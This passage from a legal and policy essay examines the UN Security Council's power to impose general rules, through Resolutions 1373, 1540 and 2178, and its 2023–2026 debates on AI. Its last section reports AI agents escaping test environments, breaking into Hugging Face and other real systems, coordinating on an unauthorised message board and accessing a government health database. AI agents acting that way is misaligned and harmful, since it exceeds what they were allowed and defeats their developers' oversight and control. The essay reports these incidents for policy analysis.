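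Australia won a change to the draft Charter that may help the critics. An earlier draft would have lifted the protection of states' domestic affairs whenever the Council acted under what became Chapter VII. Australia feared that this would let the Council recommend concessions on matters such as immigration, so it persuaded the conference to lift the protection only for "enforcement measures". Critics can argue that this exception doesn't cover an order to rewrite criminal law, because such an order enforces nothing against anyone. But the protection covers only "essentially" domestic matters, and terrorism is hardly one, since the whole UN membership regards it as an international problem.

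The delegates seem to have wanted a Council that could judge emergencies freely. They did not debate whether it could set permanent rules on banking or exports. The records are therefore better evidence that the Council has discretion over when to act than of what kinds of orders it may give.

### What the courts have decided

No international court has ruled on whether the Council had the power to adopt Resolution 1373 or 1540. Lawyers on both sides instead rely on four older cases, none of which was about general rules.

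In *Certain Expenses* (1962), the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to five, that the costs of UN peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo were "expenses of the Organization", which all members must share. The General Assembly had asked for the Court's opinion after the Soviet Union refused to pay for either operation and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. Both argued that the Charter did not oblige them to pay. The Court held that UN action suited to one of the organization's stated purposes is presumed to be within its powers, and that each UN body must, at least in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction.

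The Court added that an expense could still be valid if the wrong UN body had authorised the action. This weakens the complaint that the Council took over the Assembly's role, because a mistake about which body should act might not make a resolution void. But the case was about unpaid bills, and requiring a state to change its criminal law may take more than the presumption that was enough to make it pay its share.

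**Namibia (1971).** South Africa argued that the UN resolutions ending its right to govern Namibia were invalid. The Court said it had no power of judicial review over UN bodies, but it examined South Africa's objections because it needed to do so to answer the Council's question, and it rejected them all. It also read Article 24 as giving the Council general powers beyond those listed in particular chapters, limited only by the UN's purposes and principles. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice dissented, writing that states had set up the Council "to keep the peace, not to change the world order". Defenders of Council legislation can use the majority's reading, but the case concerned one government's presence in one territory.

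In the Lockerbie case (1992), Libya asked the International Court of Justice to protect the right it claimed under the Montreal Convention to try the two bombing suspects itself. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council ordered their surrender in Resolution 748. The Court then refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. It found provisionally that the duty to obey the Council prevailed over the Convention, but expressly left open the resolution's final legal effect.

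In 1998 the Court decided that it could hear the full case. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented, arguing that the Court could not review the Council's decisions. The parties ended the case in 2003, before the Court ruled on that question.

Duško Tadić, the first defendant before the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court. In 1995, the tribunal's appeals chamber held that it could examine the question because its own jurisdiction depended on the answer. It then ruled that Article 41 allowed the Council to create the tribunal. It found only one restriction in that article's description of measures, which was that they must not involve the use of force.

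Both sides quote the Tadić judgment. The judges held that the Charter does not leave the Council "unbound by law", but they also described a threat to the peace as more of a political concept and gave the Council wide discretion in choosing measures. Opponents point to their remark that the UN has "no legislature, in the technical sense". The judges were answering Tadić's claim that only a body like a parliament could lawfully have established the court trying him, which they rejected, and not whether the Council could make general rules. They added that the Council had a limited power to take binding decisions.

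In 1997 a trial chamber of the tribunal for Rwanda deferred more to the Council, holding that judges could not review its finding of a threat to the peace. Together, the cases make it hard to challenge when the Council acts or what means it uses, but they do not establish that those means include permanent rules for every state.

### Emergency, later practice and misuse of power

Some lawyers accept part of the critics' argument but try to justify or preserve the resolutions. In a 2007 article on Resolution 1540, Daniel Joyner accepted general resolutions only as an exceptional response to urgent threats. Several governments took a similar position before the vote in 2004. The Philippines, one of the sponsors, conceded that the resolution departed from "time-tested modes" of creating obligations but considered it exceptional. Singapore would have preferred a treaty but said that time was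 "not on our side".

An emergency exception explains why the Council might act before states can negotiate a treaty, but not why its rules should continue for decades. If urgency makes a resolution lawful, the Council should at least have to confirm periodically that the emergency continues. Martin Scheinin objected to Resolution 1373 on similar grounds in 2010. The Council renews the mandates of the supervising bodies, but not the duties imposed on states.

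Musmeci's argument from subsequent practice supports general rules against terrorism but not on other subjects. It rests on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows such practice to guide a treaty's interpretation if it shows that the parties agree on the treaty's meaning. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that an international organisation's conduct can contribute to such practice when its members support it. Conduct that some members oppose cannot show that they all agree. Hinojosa Martínez had gone further in 2008, concluding after studying the Charter's history and states' reactions that the Council has a legislative capacity.

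Musmeci's argument from practice has two weaknesses if, as Musmeci believes, Chapter VII originally covered only specific situations. States would then be changing the Charter through practice instead of interpreting it. But the Charter has its own amendment procedure, which requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members. The International Law Commission also presumes that states acting under a treaty mean to interpret it, not to amend it. The argument from practice is therefore stronger if Article 41 is ambiguous than if the critics read it correctly.

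It is also odd to read "measures" in Article 41 as including general rules about terrorism but not about weapons, since the article does not distinguish between subjects. If practice shows that general rules can be measures, it would be more natural to apply that meaning to every subject and to ask under Article 39 whether each new one threatens the peace. Musmeci's narrower conclusion is still the safer account of what states have accepted, because states can support rules against terrorists without supporting rules on other subjects.

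Wang rejects the idea that the Council has acquired legislative powers, but argues that the resolutions remain binding as acts of *détournement de pouvoir* and are not ultra vires. The French term means a misuse of power, in which an official uses a power he has for a purpose other than the one for which he received it. In French administrative law, such an act normally stays in force until a court annuls it. No international court can clearly annul a Council resolution, so the comparison offers one way to explain how a resolution could be improper and still bind.

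The comparison is less helpful in identifying what the Council did wrong. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 to fight terrorism, which it had found to be a threat to the peace, and it has these powers to deal with such threats. The critics object to the form of the order. The charge of misuse of power fits Resolution 1422 better, because the Council used Chapter VII to protect peacekeepers from prosecution without finding any threat to the peace.

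### Limits on a power to legislate

Even the defenders accept limits on what the Council may legislate about. Talmon describes it as a legislature for a single subject and says each general duty it imposes must have a genuine link to the maintenance of peace. Most international matters, especially technical and administrative ones, are therefore outside its reach. For example, the Council could not set the width of every country's territorial sea, although it could find that one country's excessive claim threatened the peace. It could not regulate financial transactions in general, only those connected with terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and perhaps those connected with organised crime or with trafficking in arms or drugs.

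Other limits come from articles that let the Council only recommend. Under Article 26, it draws up plans for a system to regulate armaments and submits them to the UN's members, which suggests that it cannot order all states to reduce their arsenals. Resolution 1540 largely avoids this limit because its prohibitions concern weapons in private hands. A binding version of the drafts on weapons in space would have been harder to reconcile with it, since those drafts dealt with what governments themselves may deploy.

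Talmon also argues that Council legislation must be proportionate and respect the integrity of treaties. Kofi Annan raised the concern about treaties in 2002, when he complained that the American proposal on peacekeepers would amend the Rome Statute. Resolution 1540 satisfies this requirement with a saving clause that leaves the parties' rights under the three weapons treaties unchanged.

Proportionality is harder to apply. Musmeci takes it to mean that a measure must be appropriate for restoring peace, but the Council need not try every milder measure first. Musmeci finds that the resolutions on foreign fighters pass this test, largely because states called them appropriate. But governments may praise a measure because it gives them powers they wanted. A stricter test would compare each duty with what it achieves. The duty in Resolution 1373 to freeze all of a terrorist's funds, with no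 exception for food or rent, might fail that test, although a ban on knowingly paying for an attack would easily pass.

Musmeci adds three conditions for future legislation: broad consultation, compliance with human rights (including fair procedures), and some freedom for each state in how it carries out its duties. Article 31 of the Charter gives some support to consultation, because it lets any UN member take part in a discussion, without a vote, but only if the Council decides that the member's interests are specially affected. Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007) considers non-proliferation an acceptable field for legislation because it is clearly defined and close to the Council's mandate. It would also hold the Council to *jus cogens*, the basic rules that no state may set aside, such as the prohibition of genocide.

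Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge Bosnia had appointed to the International Court of Justice for its genocide case against Yugoslavia, raised that last limit in 1993. A Council arms embargo was preventing Bosnia from buying weapons to defend itself, and Lauterpacht wrote in a separate opinion that a Council resolution could not prevail over a rule of *jus cogens*. The Court did not rule on the embargo. Few lawyers would disagree with Lauterpacht's principle, but it would stop only extreme orders and has little bearing on laws about banks or export licences.

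### Who could strike down a resolution?

At San Francisco, Belgium proposed giving the International Court of Justice a role in settling disputes about the Charter's meaning. The conference decided instead that each UN body would interpret the parts that concerned its own work. The committee on legal problems added that an interpretation would have no binding force if it was not generally acceptable, but did not say who would decide whether states accepted it.

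A government cannot sue the Council, because only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. It could sue other states that relied on a resolution, as Libya did, but it would need a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction, and the judgment would bind only the parties. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on whether Resolution 1373 or 1540 exceeded the Council's powers, and no permanent member could veto the request, but it has never done so. The opinion would not be binding, though one against the Council would make it much harder to insist that states comply.

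A state could also declare that a resolution exceeds the Council's powers (ultra vires) and refuse to obey it. Talmon holds that only lawful decisions bind, so a state whose objection was correct would not be breaching any duty. But Article 25 would mean little if each state could decide for itself which resolutions were lawful, and the presumption in *Certain Expenses* puts the burden on the state that objects.

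Courts closer to the individuals affected have had more success, but they have ruled on the laws that carry out resolutions, not on the resolutions themselves. In 2001 the committee for the Taliban and al-Qaeda sanctions put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list, and the EU froze his assets by regulation without showing him the evidence. In 2005 a lower EU court dismissed his case, holding that it could review the Council's decision only against *jus cogens*.

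On appeal in 2008, the EU's Court of Justice held that it could fully review any EU regulation for compliance with fundamental rights, including one that carried out a Security Council order. It annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi and a Swedish foundation, because they could not defend themselves or obtain effective review by a court. The judges said they were not questioning the resolution's priority in international law. They kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU then listed Kadi again, and his case ended in 2013, nine months after the UN committee removed his name.

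In *Ahmed* (2010), the British Supreme Court struck down the order implementing Resolution 1373 because it allowed assets to be frozen on suspicion alone. Powell notes that the case also covered a second order, which gave effect to the UN's own list of al-Qaeda and Taliban suspects. Although ministers had done what the Council required, the court annulled the part of that order that automatically froze the assets of everyone on the list. Those people had no effective way to challenge their listing in court, and Parliament had not clearly allowed ministers to take away their right to do so.

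A national government in this position can face conflicting duties, because it must obey its courts but remains bound by the resolution and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for failing to carry it out. In Britain, a separate EU regulation kept the freezes on the listed suspects in place. Such a conflict is easier to avoid under Resolution 1373 because it leaves governments to identify the targets and design the procedure, so a court can usually insist on a fair hearing without contradicting the Council's orders.

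Neither judgment affected the validity of a resolution, but such legal challenges did put pressure on the Council. In 2009 it created the post of ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda and Taliban list. Powell objects that this official could not change a decision, and that the states that had listed someone could still block removal. The Council partly met the objection in 2011. A recommendation to remove a name now takes effect unless the whole committee votes to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. No such official reviews asset freezes under Resolution 1373.

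## Whether fifteen states should make law for all

Even if the Charter lets the Security Council legislate, governments may resent its rules or quietly ignore them. The rules would be legal, but their legitimacy depends on whether the states that must obey them accept that the Council was entitled to decide. Most governments welcomed Resolution 1373 in 2001, although some lawyers thought it exceeded the Council's powers. Conversely, most UN members could regard a lawful resolution as an imposition.

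The Council needs this acceptance more than a national parliament does, because it has no police or customs officers of its own. Farrall and Halliday point out in *Transnational Legal Order through Rule of Law* that the Council relies on states to carry out its decisions in good faith. According to Chesterman's report on the 2004 panel discussion, the ultimate check on the Council is that states can refuse to comply.

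Governments have long complained about how the Council makes decisions. *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council* (Binder and Heupel, 2015) examines seven General Assembly debates, held between 1991 and 2009, on the Council's annual reports. Of the 1,531 statements that judged the Council, 73 per cent were negative. Procedure drew the most criticism, including complaints about secrecy, the veto and the limited number of seats. The Council's performance came second, and few speakers asked whether it had stayed within its legal mandate.

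The study may understate the legal objections. It covers every third annual debate, so it leaves out the October 2001 debate, in which Costa Rica said the Council had begun to legislate. The share of positive statements peaked at 36 per cent in 2003 and fell to 19 per cent in 2006. Law-making may have had little to do with that fall, since governments had also failed in 2005 to agree on enlarging the Council.

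### Unequal seats and the veto

Only 15 of the UN's 193 member states sit on the Council at any time. Five of the seats are permanent, and none of these belongs to an African or Latin American country. Other states may be able to speak before the Council adopts a general rule, but they cannot vote on it, even though they will have to write it into their own law.

The formal justification is Article 24 of the Charter, in which UN members agreed that the Council acts on their behalf. Hou therefore calls the Council a "miniature forum" working for all of them. This description fits the ten elected members better than the permanent five, which nobody can vote out. But even the elected members are hard to hold to account, because none can serve two terms in a row, so the General Assembly cannot reward or punish them by deciding whether to re-elect them when their terms end.

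Binder and Heupel found that states on the Council criticised it less than other states did, which suggests that adding seats might win over a few more governments. But Chesterman's panel report expresses doubt that enlarging the Council to 24 members, as a UN panel proposed in 2004, would solve the problem. Those 24 states would still make law for about 170 others. Giving every state an equal vote also has drawbacks, because in the General Assembly Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India.

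The veto is harder to defend, because a permanent member can help write rules for everyone and block any rule aimed at its own conduct, as Russia did in 2024 when it vetoed the draft on weapons in space. Farrall and Halliday consider safeguards against arbitrary power, such as applying the law to rulers and providing somewhere to challenge it, and find that the Council struggles to satisfy most of them.

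The American lawyer José Alvarez made the best-known version of this criticism in a 2003 article on "hegemonic international law", meaning law that a dominant state shapes to suit itself while avoiding limits on its own freedom. Musmeci notes that Alvarez objected that the Council used Resolution 1373 to go beyond what states had agreed in the 1999 financing convention, without waiting for enough states to join the convention. A later article in the online journal global-e connects hegemonic law with the "unipolar moment" after the Cold War, when no other country could match American power.

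The United States drafted Resolution 1373, which supports much of this account. But it could not dictate law through the Council, because it needed nine votes and no veto from China or Russia. In 2004 it had to abandon the peacekeepers' exemption because it could not get the votes. Ahrnens adds that international law is useful to great powers only while it appears objective, so a state that exploits it too openly makes it less useful.

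Kim Lane Scheppele's criticism, as Farrall and Halliday summarise it, fits the voting record better because it concerns all five permanent members. In her view, these governments were otherwise divided but united against terrorism, and they sacrificed the rule of law to expediency. Russia, for instance, was fighting a war in Chechnya in 2001 and had its own reasons to support broad duties to act against terrorists.

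Hou also raises the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, that equality is not an improvement if the only way to achieve it is to make some people worse off and nobody better off. Ending the Council's law-making would restore equality among states, but it might leave all of them more exposed to weapons smugglers. The objection is a reasonable defence of a rule that benefits nearly everyone, but it does not justify the peacekeepers' exemption, which mainly benefited the United States.

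### Too little deliberation

Johnstone (2008), in *Legislation and adjudication in the UN security council*, is more concerned with the quality of the Council's discussions. He draws on the theory of deliberative democracy, in which a decision earns acceptance when its makers exchange reasons with the people affected. He finds a "deliberative deficit" in the Council and recommends reforms to reduce it. He expects better deliberation to make such decisions more effective, because carrying them out requires broad international support.

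Improving the Council's deliberation, unlike redistributing its seats, does not require amending the Charter. At the 2004 panel, the lawyer Thomas Franck suggested that the Council add to its rules of procedure a duty to consult on resolutions that are general in effect. Regional groups and groups with special interests could speak for their members, which would save time. The Council could add this duty at any time because it sets its own rules, which have been provisional since 1946.

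The early reporting record does not support Johnstone's prediction about effectiveness. States reported much faster on Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted without debate, than on Resolution 1540, which followed an open debate. The shock of the September 11 attacks probably explains much of the difference, so the comparison does not refute him, but it suggests that alarm can produce quick cooperation without much deliberation.

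The texts of the two resolutions show the benefits of debate. The sponsors of Resolution 1540 lengthened its deadlines and limited its references to treaties after other governments complained. Before the 2001 vote on Resolution 1373, hardly anyone had a chance to point out that its asset freeze made no exception for food or rent. Fifteen months later, in Resolution 1452, the Council allowed such exceptions in its separate sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but it did not amend Resolution 1373.

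Diplomats can reply that governments make concessions more easily in private, while public meetings fill with prepared speeches. Private talks before Resolution 2178 helped attract more than 100 supporters. But these talks left no public record, so we cannot tell whether the supporters shaped the text or just added their names.

### What states lose without a treaty

Tsagourias (2011), in *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter*, quotes another objection from Alvarez, that Council legislation bypasses the multilateral treaty, the vehicle "par excellence of community interest". In treaty negotiations, a state can demand something in return for its signature. At the conference on the law of the sea, for example, coastal states gained rights over fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore, while naval powers secured passage through straits.

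The Non-Proliferation Treaty involved a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate disarmament. Many of the same states raised disarmament again during the debate on Resolution 1540, but got only a mention in the preamble. They had little to bargain with, because the Council could bind them without their consent.

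A state can often join a treaty with a reservation to an article it dislikes, but a resolution binds every state in full. States also cannot withdraw from a resolution, although they could withdraw from the financing convention.

Powerful states also exert pressure in treaty negotiations, and a resolution can lead governments to join a treaty. Musmeci counts 188 parties to the financing convention, up from four when the Council adopted Resolution 1373, and attributes the growth to the resolution. This is plausible, because governments gained much less by staying out once the Council had made the convention's main duties compulsory. Other pressures, especially from the Financial Action Task Force, probably helped too.

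### Rules that one state can keep in force

States could more easily accept losing the chance to bargain over the rules if the rules expired. But Resolution 1373 has no expiry date, and any permanent member can veto a resolution to end it, a power known as the "reverse veto". France alone could therefore keep it in force against the wishes of the other fourteen Council members and the rest of the General Assembly.

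Permanent rules have some advantages. Banks and prosecutors need stable laws, and neither terrorism nor weapons smuggling has an obvious end date. Permanent rules also mean the Council doesn't have to reopen an agreement whenever relations among its members deteriorate.

*The UN Security Council and the Rule of Law* (Chesterman, 2008) proposes a sunset clause, which would end a legislative resolution after a set period unless the Council voted to renew it. It is the final report of a four-year Austrian initiative that brought together diplomats, UN officials and scholars. The report also advises the Council to prefer provisional responses to permanent solutions.

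A sunset clause would prevent a permanent member from keeping a rule in force indefinitely by vetoing its repeal, but it would let any permanent member end a useful rule by vetoing its renewal, or threaten a veto to get something unrelated. If the duties in Resolutions 1373 and 1540 had come up for renewal in 2026, the quarrel over Iran that left both committees without chairs might have held up the renewal too.

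The Council could reduce this risk by setting a ten-year term, as it has twice done for the 1540 Committee, so that renewals would be rare. Or it could provide for its rule to lapse, without a further vote, once a treaty on the same subject had a certain number of parties. Either way, a lapse would probably do limited damage at first, because countries that had already passed the necessary laws would not have to repeal them.

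### What states could do for themselves

Tsagourias is concerned with how far the Council intrudes on matters that states could handle themselves. He doubts that legal arguments can stop the UN from gaining power at its members' expense, because there are no legally enforceable criteria and no compulsory way to settle disputes. He proposes relying on subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority acts only where it can do a job better than a lower one.

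Pope Pius XI set out the principle of subsidiarity in a 1931 encyclical, and the EU's members later wrote it into their treaties. Tsagourias finds it reflected in Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which protects states' domestic affairs. He would use it to decide who should make a rule and how they should exercise that power.

Controls on smuggling seem a good subject for a common rule, because a country gains little from strict export controls if a buyer can send the same goods through a neighbour's port. The case is weaker for the duty in Resolution 2396 to develop systems for collecting fingerprints and other biometric data. A country with few foreign visitors and no known terrorists might reasonably prefer to spend the money on its police.

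Subsidiarity also favours requests over orders when a request might be enough. In Resolution 1918 (2010), for example, the Council called on all states to make piracy a crime but did not oblige them to. But governments that profit from weak laws can ignore a request, and their cooperation may matter most.

The principle is less helpful for choosing between a resolution and a treaty, since both set rules above the level of the state. It also has the weakness that Tsagourias sees in legal limits, because no court could make the Council respect it. The Austrian initiative likewise concluded that the most important limit on the Council is self-restraint.

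### What speed and reach are worth

Resolution 1373's main advantage over the financing convention was that it bound more states. When the convention entered into force in April 2002, it bound only a small minority of states, while the resolution already bound every UN member. Supporters of Council legislation often cite its speed, but a resolution sometimes saves little time, and the Council had adopted this one just over six months before the convention took effect.

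States can take years to implement resolutions that the Council adopts quickly. The Philippines took eleven years to pass an export-control law after sponsoring Resolution 1540, and most states still lacked full passenger-data systems seven years after Resolution 2396.

The better defence of law-making by the Council is that its resolutions can bind every UN member, which matters especially for dangers that can move to wherever the law is weakest. In April 2005, a year after Resolution 1540, the General Assembly adopted a convention on nuclear terrorism that governments had been negotiating since 1998. The slower process produced a better rule in one respect, because the convention covers dirty bombs and the resolution largely does not. But the convention entered into force only in 2007, and roughly a third of UN members have still not joined.

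Another defence of law-making by the Council is that governments later accepted the rules. Their acceptance is better evidence of legitimacy than of legality, because legitimacy depends on what those under a rule accept. The wide support for the resolutions on foreign fighters is therefore some evidence that they are legitimate, even if many governments had selfish reasons for giving it. But the rules also affect people who had no part in that acceptance, such as an airline passenger whose name is on a watch list by mistake.

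States may also lose respect for the Council if it does too little. Johnstone (2024) argues in *Restoring the Legitimacy of the Security Council* that the Council's current crisis of legitimacy comes mainly from failing to respond to many threats to peace. This is a reason not to rule out Council legislation altogether. But many governments expect the Council to stop wars before anything else, and general rules on banking or border control would not make up for failing to do that.

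### Five conditions and three resolutions

Chesterman recommends that before adopting a legislative resolution, the Council hold an open debate and consult widely, including with states the rule would especially affect. He also recommends that it provide for a later review. Several governments accepted Resolution 1540 only because they considered it urgent. Musmeci would leave states some freedom in how they carry out legislative resolutions, and other critics want the Council to respect existing treaties. The table applies five of these conditions to three resolutions.

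| Condition | Resolution 1373 (2001) | Resolution 1540 (2004) | Resolution 2178 (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open debate before the vote | No: two days from draft to adoption | Yes: 51 speakers, six days before the vote | Partly: wide private consultation, but speeches only after the vote |
| Urgency | Yes: seventeen days after the attacks | Partly: the Khan network was real, but Pakistan denied that the danger was imminent | Yes: thousands of people had already left to fight |
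| Time limit on the duties | No | No: only the committee's mandate had one | No |
| Respect for existing treaties | No: copied a treaty's duties without most of its safeguards | Yes: a saving clause covers the three weapons treaties | Partly: no dedicated treaty existed, but the entry ban has no express protection for refugees |
| Discretion in implementation | Yes: states choose the targets, the procedures and the meaning of terrorism | Yes: "appropriate effective" laws | Partly: the Council specified the offences but did not define terrorism |

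Resolution 1540 meets the most conditions but aroused the most opposition, while Resolution 2178 meets fewer and had by far the most supporters. Governments complain about procedure when they discuss the Council in general, but they seem willing to overlook it when they want a particular rule. The conditions are therefore a poor guide to whether states will welcome a resolution, though they may still help the Council write a better one.

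The Austrian initiative recommended sunset clauses and open debates, but the Council followed neither recommendation when it adopted Resolution 2178 six years later. The permanent members have little reason to accept a time limit, since each can veto the repeal of any rule it wants to keep.

Resolution 1373 left governments free to choose their own procedures and to decide who counts as a terrorist. This allowed them to give suspects a fair procedure, and in 2006, as Musmeci notes, an EU court insisted on one. It annulled the EU measure freezing the funds of an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, because the EU had violated the group's rights of defence and its right to a fair hearing. But a government can also use its discretion to label its peaceful critics terrorists. It would be safer to let states choose their procedures but define the targets more tightly.

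An open debate need not take long, so the Council can hold one even when a matter is urgent. In 2002 it held an open debate on the peacekeepers' exemption only two days before the vote. A similar delay in 2001 would have given other governments time to read Resolution 1373 before it bound them.

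## The Security Council's discussions of AI, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council first met on artificial intelligence in July 2023 and had discussed it again several times by the end of November 2026. None of these meetings produced even a non-binding resolution. They are still useful evidence about the prospects for binding rules, because the five permanent members stated their positions in public.

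### From a British initiative to an American refusal

Britain convened the first meeting, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. He said the world urgently needed to shape how AI is governed because the technology "knows no borders". According to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

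The United States convened the second meeting on 19 December 2024, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair. Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Council to act decisively to establish international guardrails for AI, according to Global Issues' *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024). Britain praised American leadership in AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, in a statement the UK government published as *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

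Nine months later, under President Donald Trump, the American position was very different. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate on 24 September 2025, at which the American representative said his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He also called a fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

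Several other governments wanted more regulation. Panama called urgently for an international regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone wanted one that would limit the power of a few countries and companies over everyone else. Poland, which was not on the Council, said that the Council could lead the development of rules for AI in armed conflict. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, also briefed the meeting. The transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) records him asking for better technology to verify international agreements, because countries that do not trust each other need to be able to check that promises are kept.

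According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Council's members broadly agreed that misuse of AI could threaten peace, but disagreed about what the Council should do. Some wanted it to follow the technology closely so that it could prevent threats. Others preferred to address AI in the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia worried that the Council would pre-empt the existing talks on cybersecurity and on autonomous weapons.

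In August 2025, the General Assembly had also set the terms for a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all UN members can take part. Governments that want to keep AI out of the Council can now point to these as a working alternative, which they could not do in 2023.

On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term on the Council, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with Denmark, Greece and France, the only permanent member to sign. The four countries recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security and promised to "remain seized" of AI's implications for both, which in UN language means keeping the subject under consideration. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, welcomed the statement but noted that it took no position on how to govern AI. The Center attributed the careful wording to divisions among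 UN members over whether the Council should have any role.

### The incidents behind the September 2026 briefing

On 2 September 2026, the Council held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. Nine days later, it marked the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks that included a dispute over wording about new technology. Presidential statements need the agreement of all fifteen members and are not binding.

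France, which held the presidency that month, then convened a ministerial briefing for 23 September on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the risk that people lose control of it.

By then, these risks had already led to real incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI's agents had also been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached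 other organisations' real systems during tests.

The UN's scientific panel described the July incident just as the General Assembly opened, and found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports both details. It also notes that 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

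Before the Assembly met, more than 20 leaders, mostly European, called for binding safety measures. The United States and China did not join them. On 22 September Trump told the Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day the heads of two leading American AI companies asked the Council for international rules.

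### France's case for the Council's involvement

France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses, especially in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. On this reasoning, AI falls within the Council's remit because it could help someone carry out an attack that the Council would already regard as a security matter. The argument is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, since the Council declared their proliferation a threat to the peace in Resolution 1540. It applies less well to the other half of the meeting's subject, AI systems that escape their developers' control, because such systems may do harm without anyone having planned an attack.

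The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, drew a broader comparison with the beginning of the atomic age. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he said the international community had to regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. The history of nuclear energy offers limited support for having the Council regulate AI. Governments negotiated the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty among themselves, and the Council imposed general duties on nuclear materials only in 2004.

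### What the four briefers asked for

Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, briefed the Council alongside the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had also received invitations but did not brief the Council. The table draws mainly on *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

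| Briefer | On AI incidents | On standards and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Licensing of frontier AI; agreements that promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Fast, accurate reporting and classification; secure channels for sharing warnings | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks |
| Amodei | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Narrow agreements first; ways to verify commitments; common tests for misuse and loss of control |
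| Delangue | Stronger disclosure standards, possibly with mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did | More use of open-source AI |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents. Governments would probably accept this request most easily, because a country can report an accident without agreeing to limit what its companies build. Reporting would still require a definition of an incident, which is why Bengio put the definition first.

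Bengio's call for licensing was the most demanding request, because a licensing system needs an authority that can refuse permission, and no UN body has that power over AI companies. He told the Council that the agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He also criticized the companies for admitting that their products posed catastrophic risks while offering no convincing technical solutions. He rejected their claim to be trapped in a race, saying that the race resulted from their own choices and that they could slow down.

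Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He named two main risks, misuse and models that advance beyond their developers' control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that he considered both serious enough for the Council to handle, rather than only ministries of economics or technology. Resolution 1540 already requires every state to prohibit private groups from making biological weapons, whatever tools they use, so a ban on this use of AI would add little unless it also placed duties on the companies that develop the models.

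Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe and under control. He did not say who would judge the evidence. He also told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he wanted accountable governments to shape those decisions through democratic processes, and said this would require cooperation between rival countries.

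Delangue ran the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, but he was the least alarmed of the four. He warned that science-fiction imagery was frightening the public and should not drive decisions. He thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, whether between attackers and defenders or between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted to spread open-source tools, which could conflict with Bengio's remedy, because a licence is hard to enforce once anyone can download and modify a model.

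The executives also had commercial interests in the rules they proposed. Common tests could cost a small competitor more than a large company, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

### The permanent members' positions

**The United States** opposed new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He accepted that governments could discuss AI in the Council and elsewhere, but warned that these discussions must not "drift toward global governance". This position allows the Council to hold meetings on AI but leaves very little room for a resolution that imposes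 duties.

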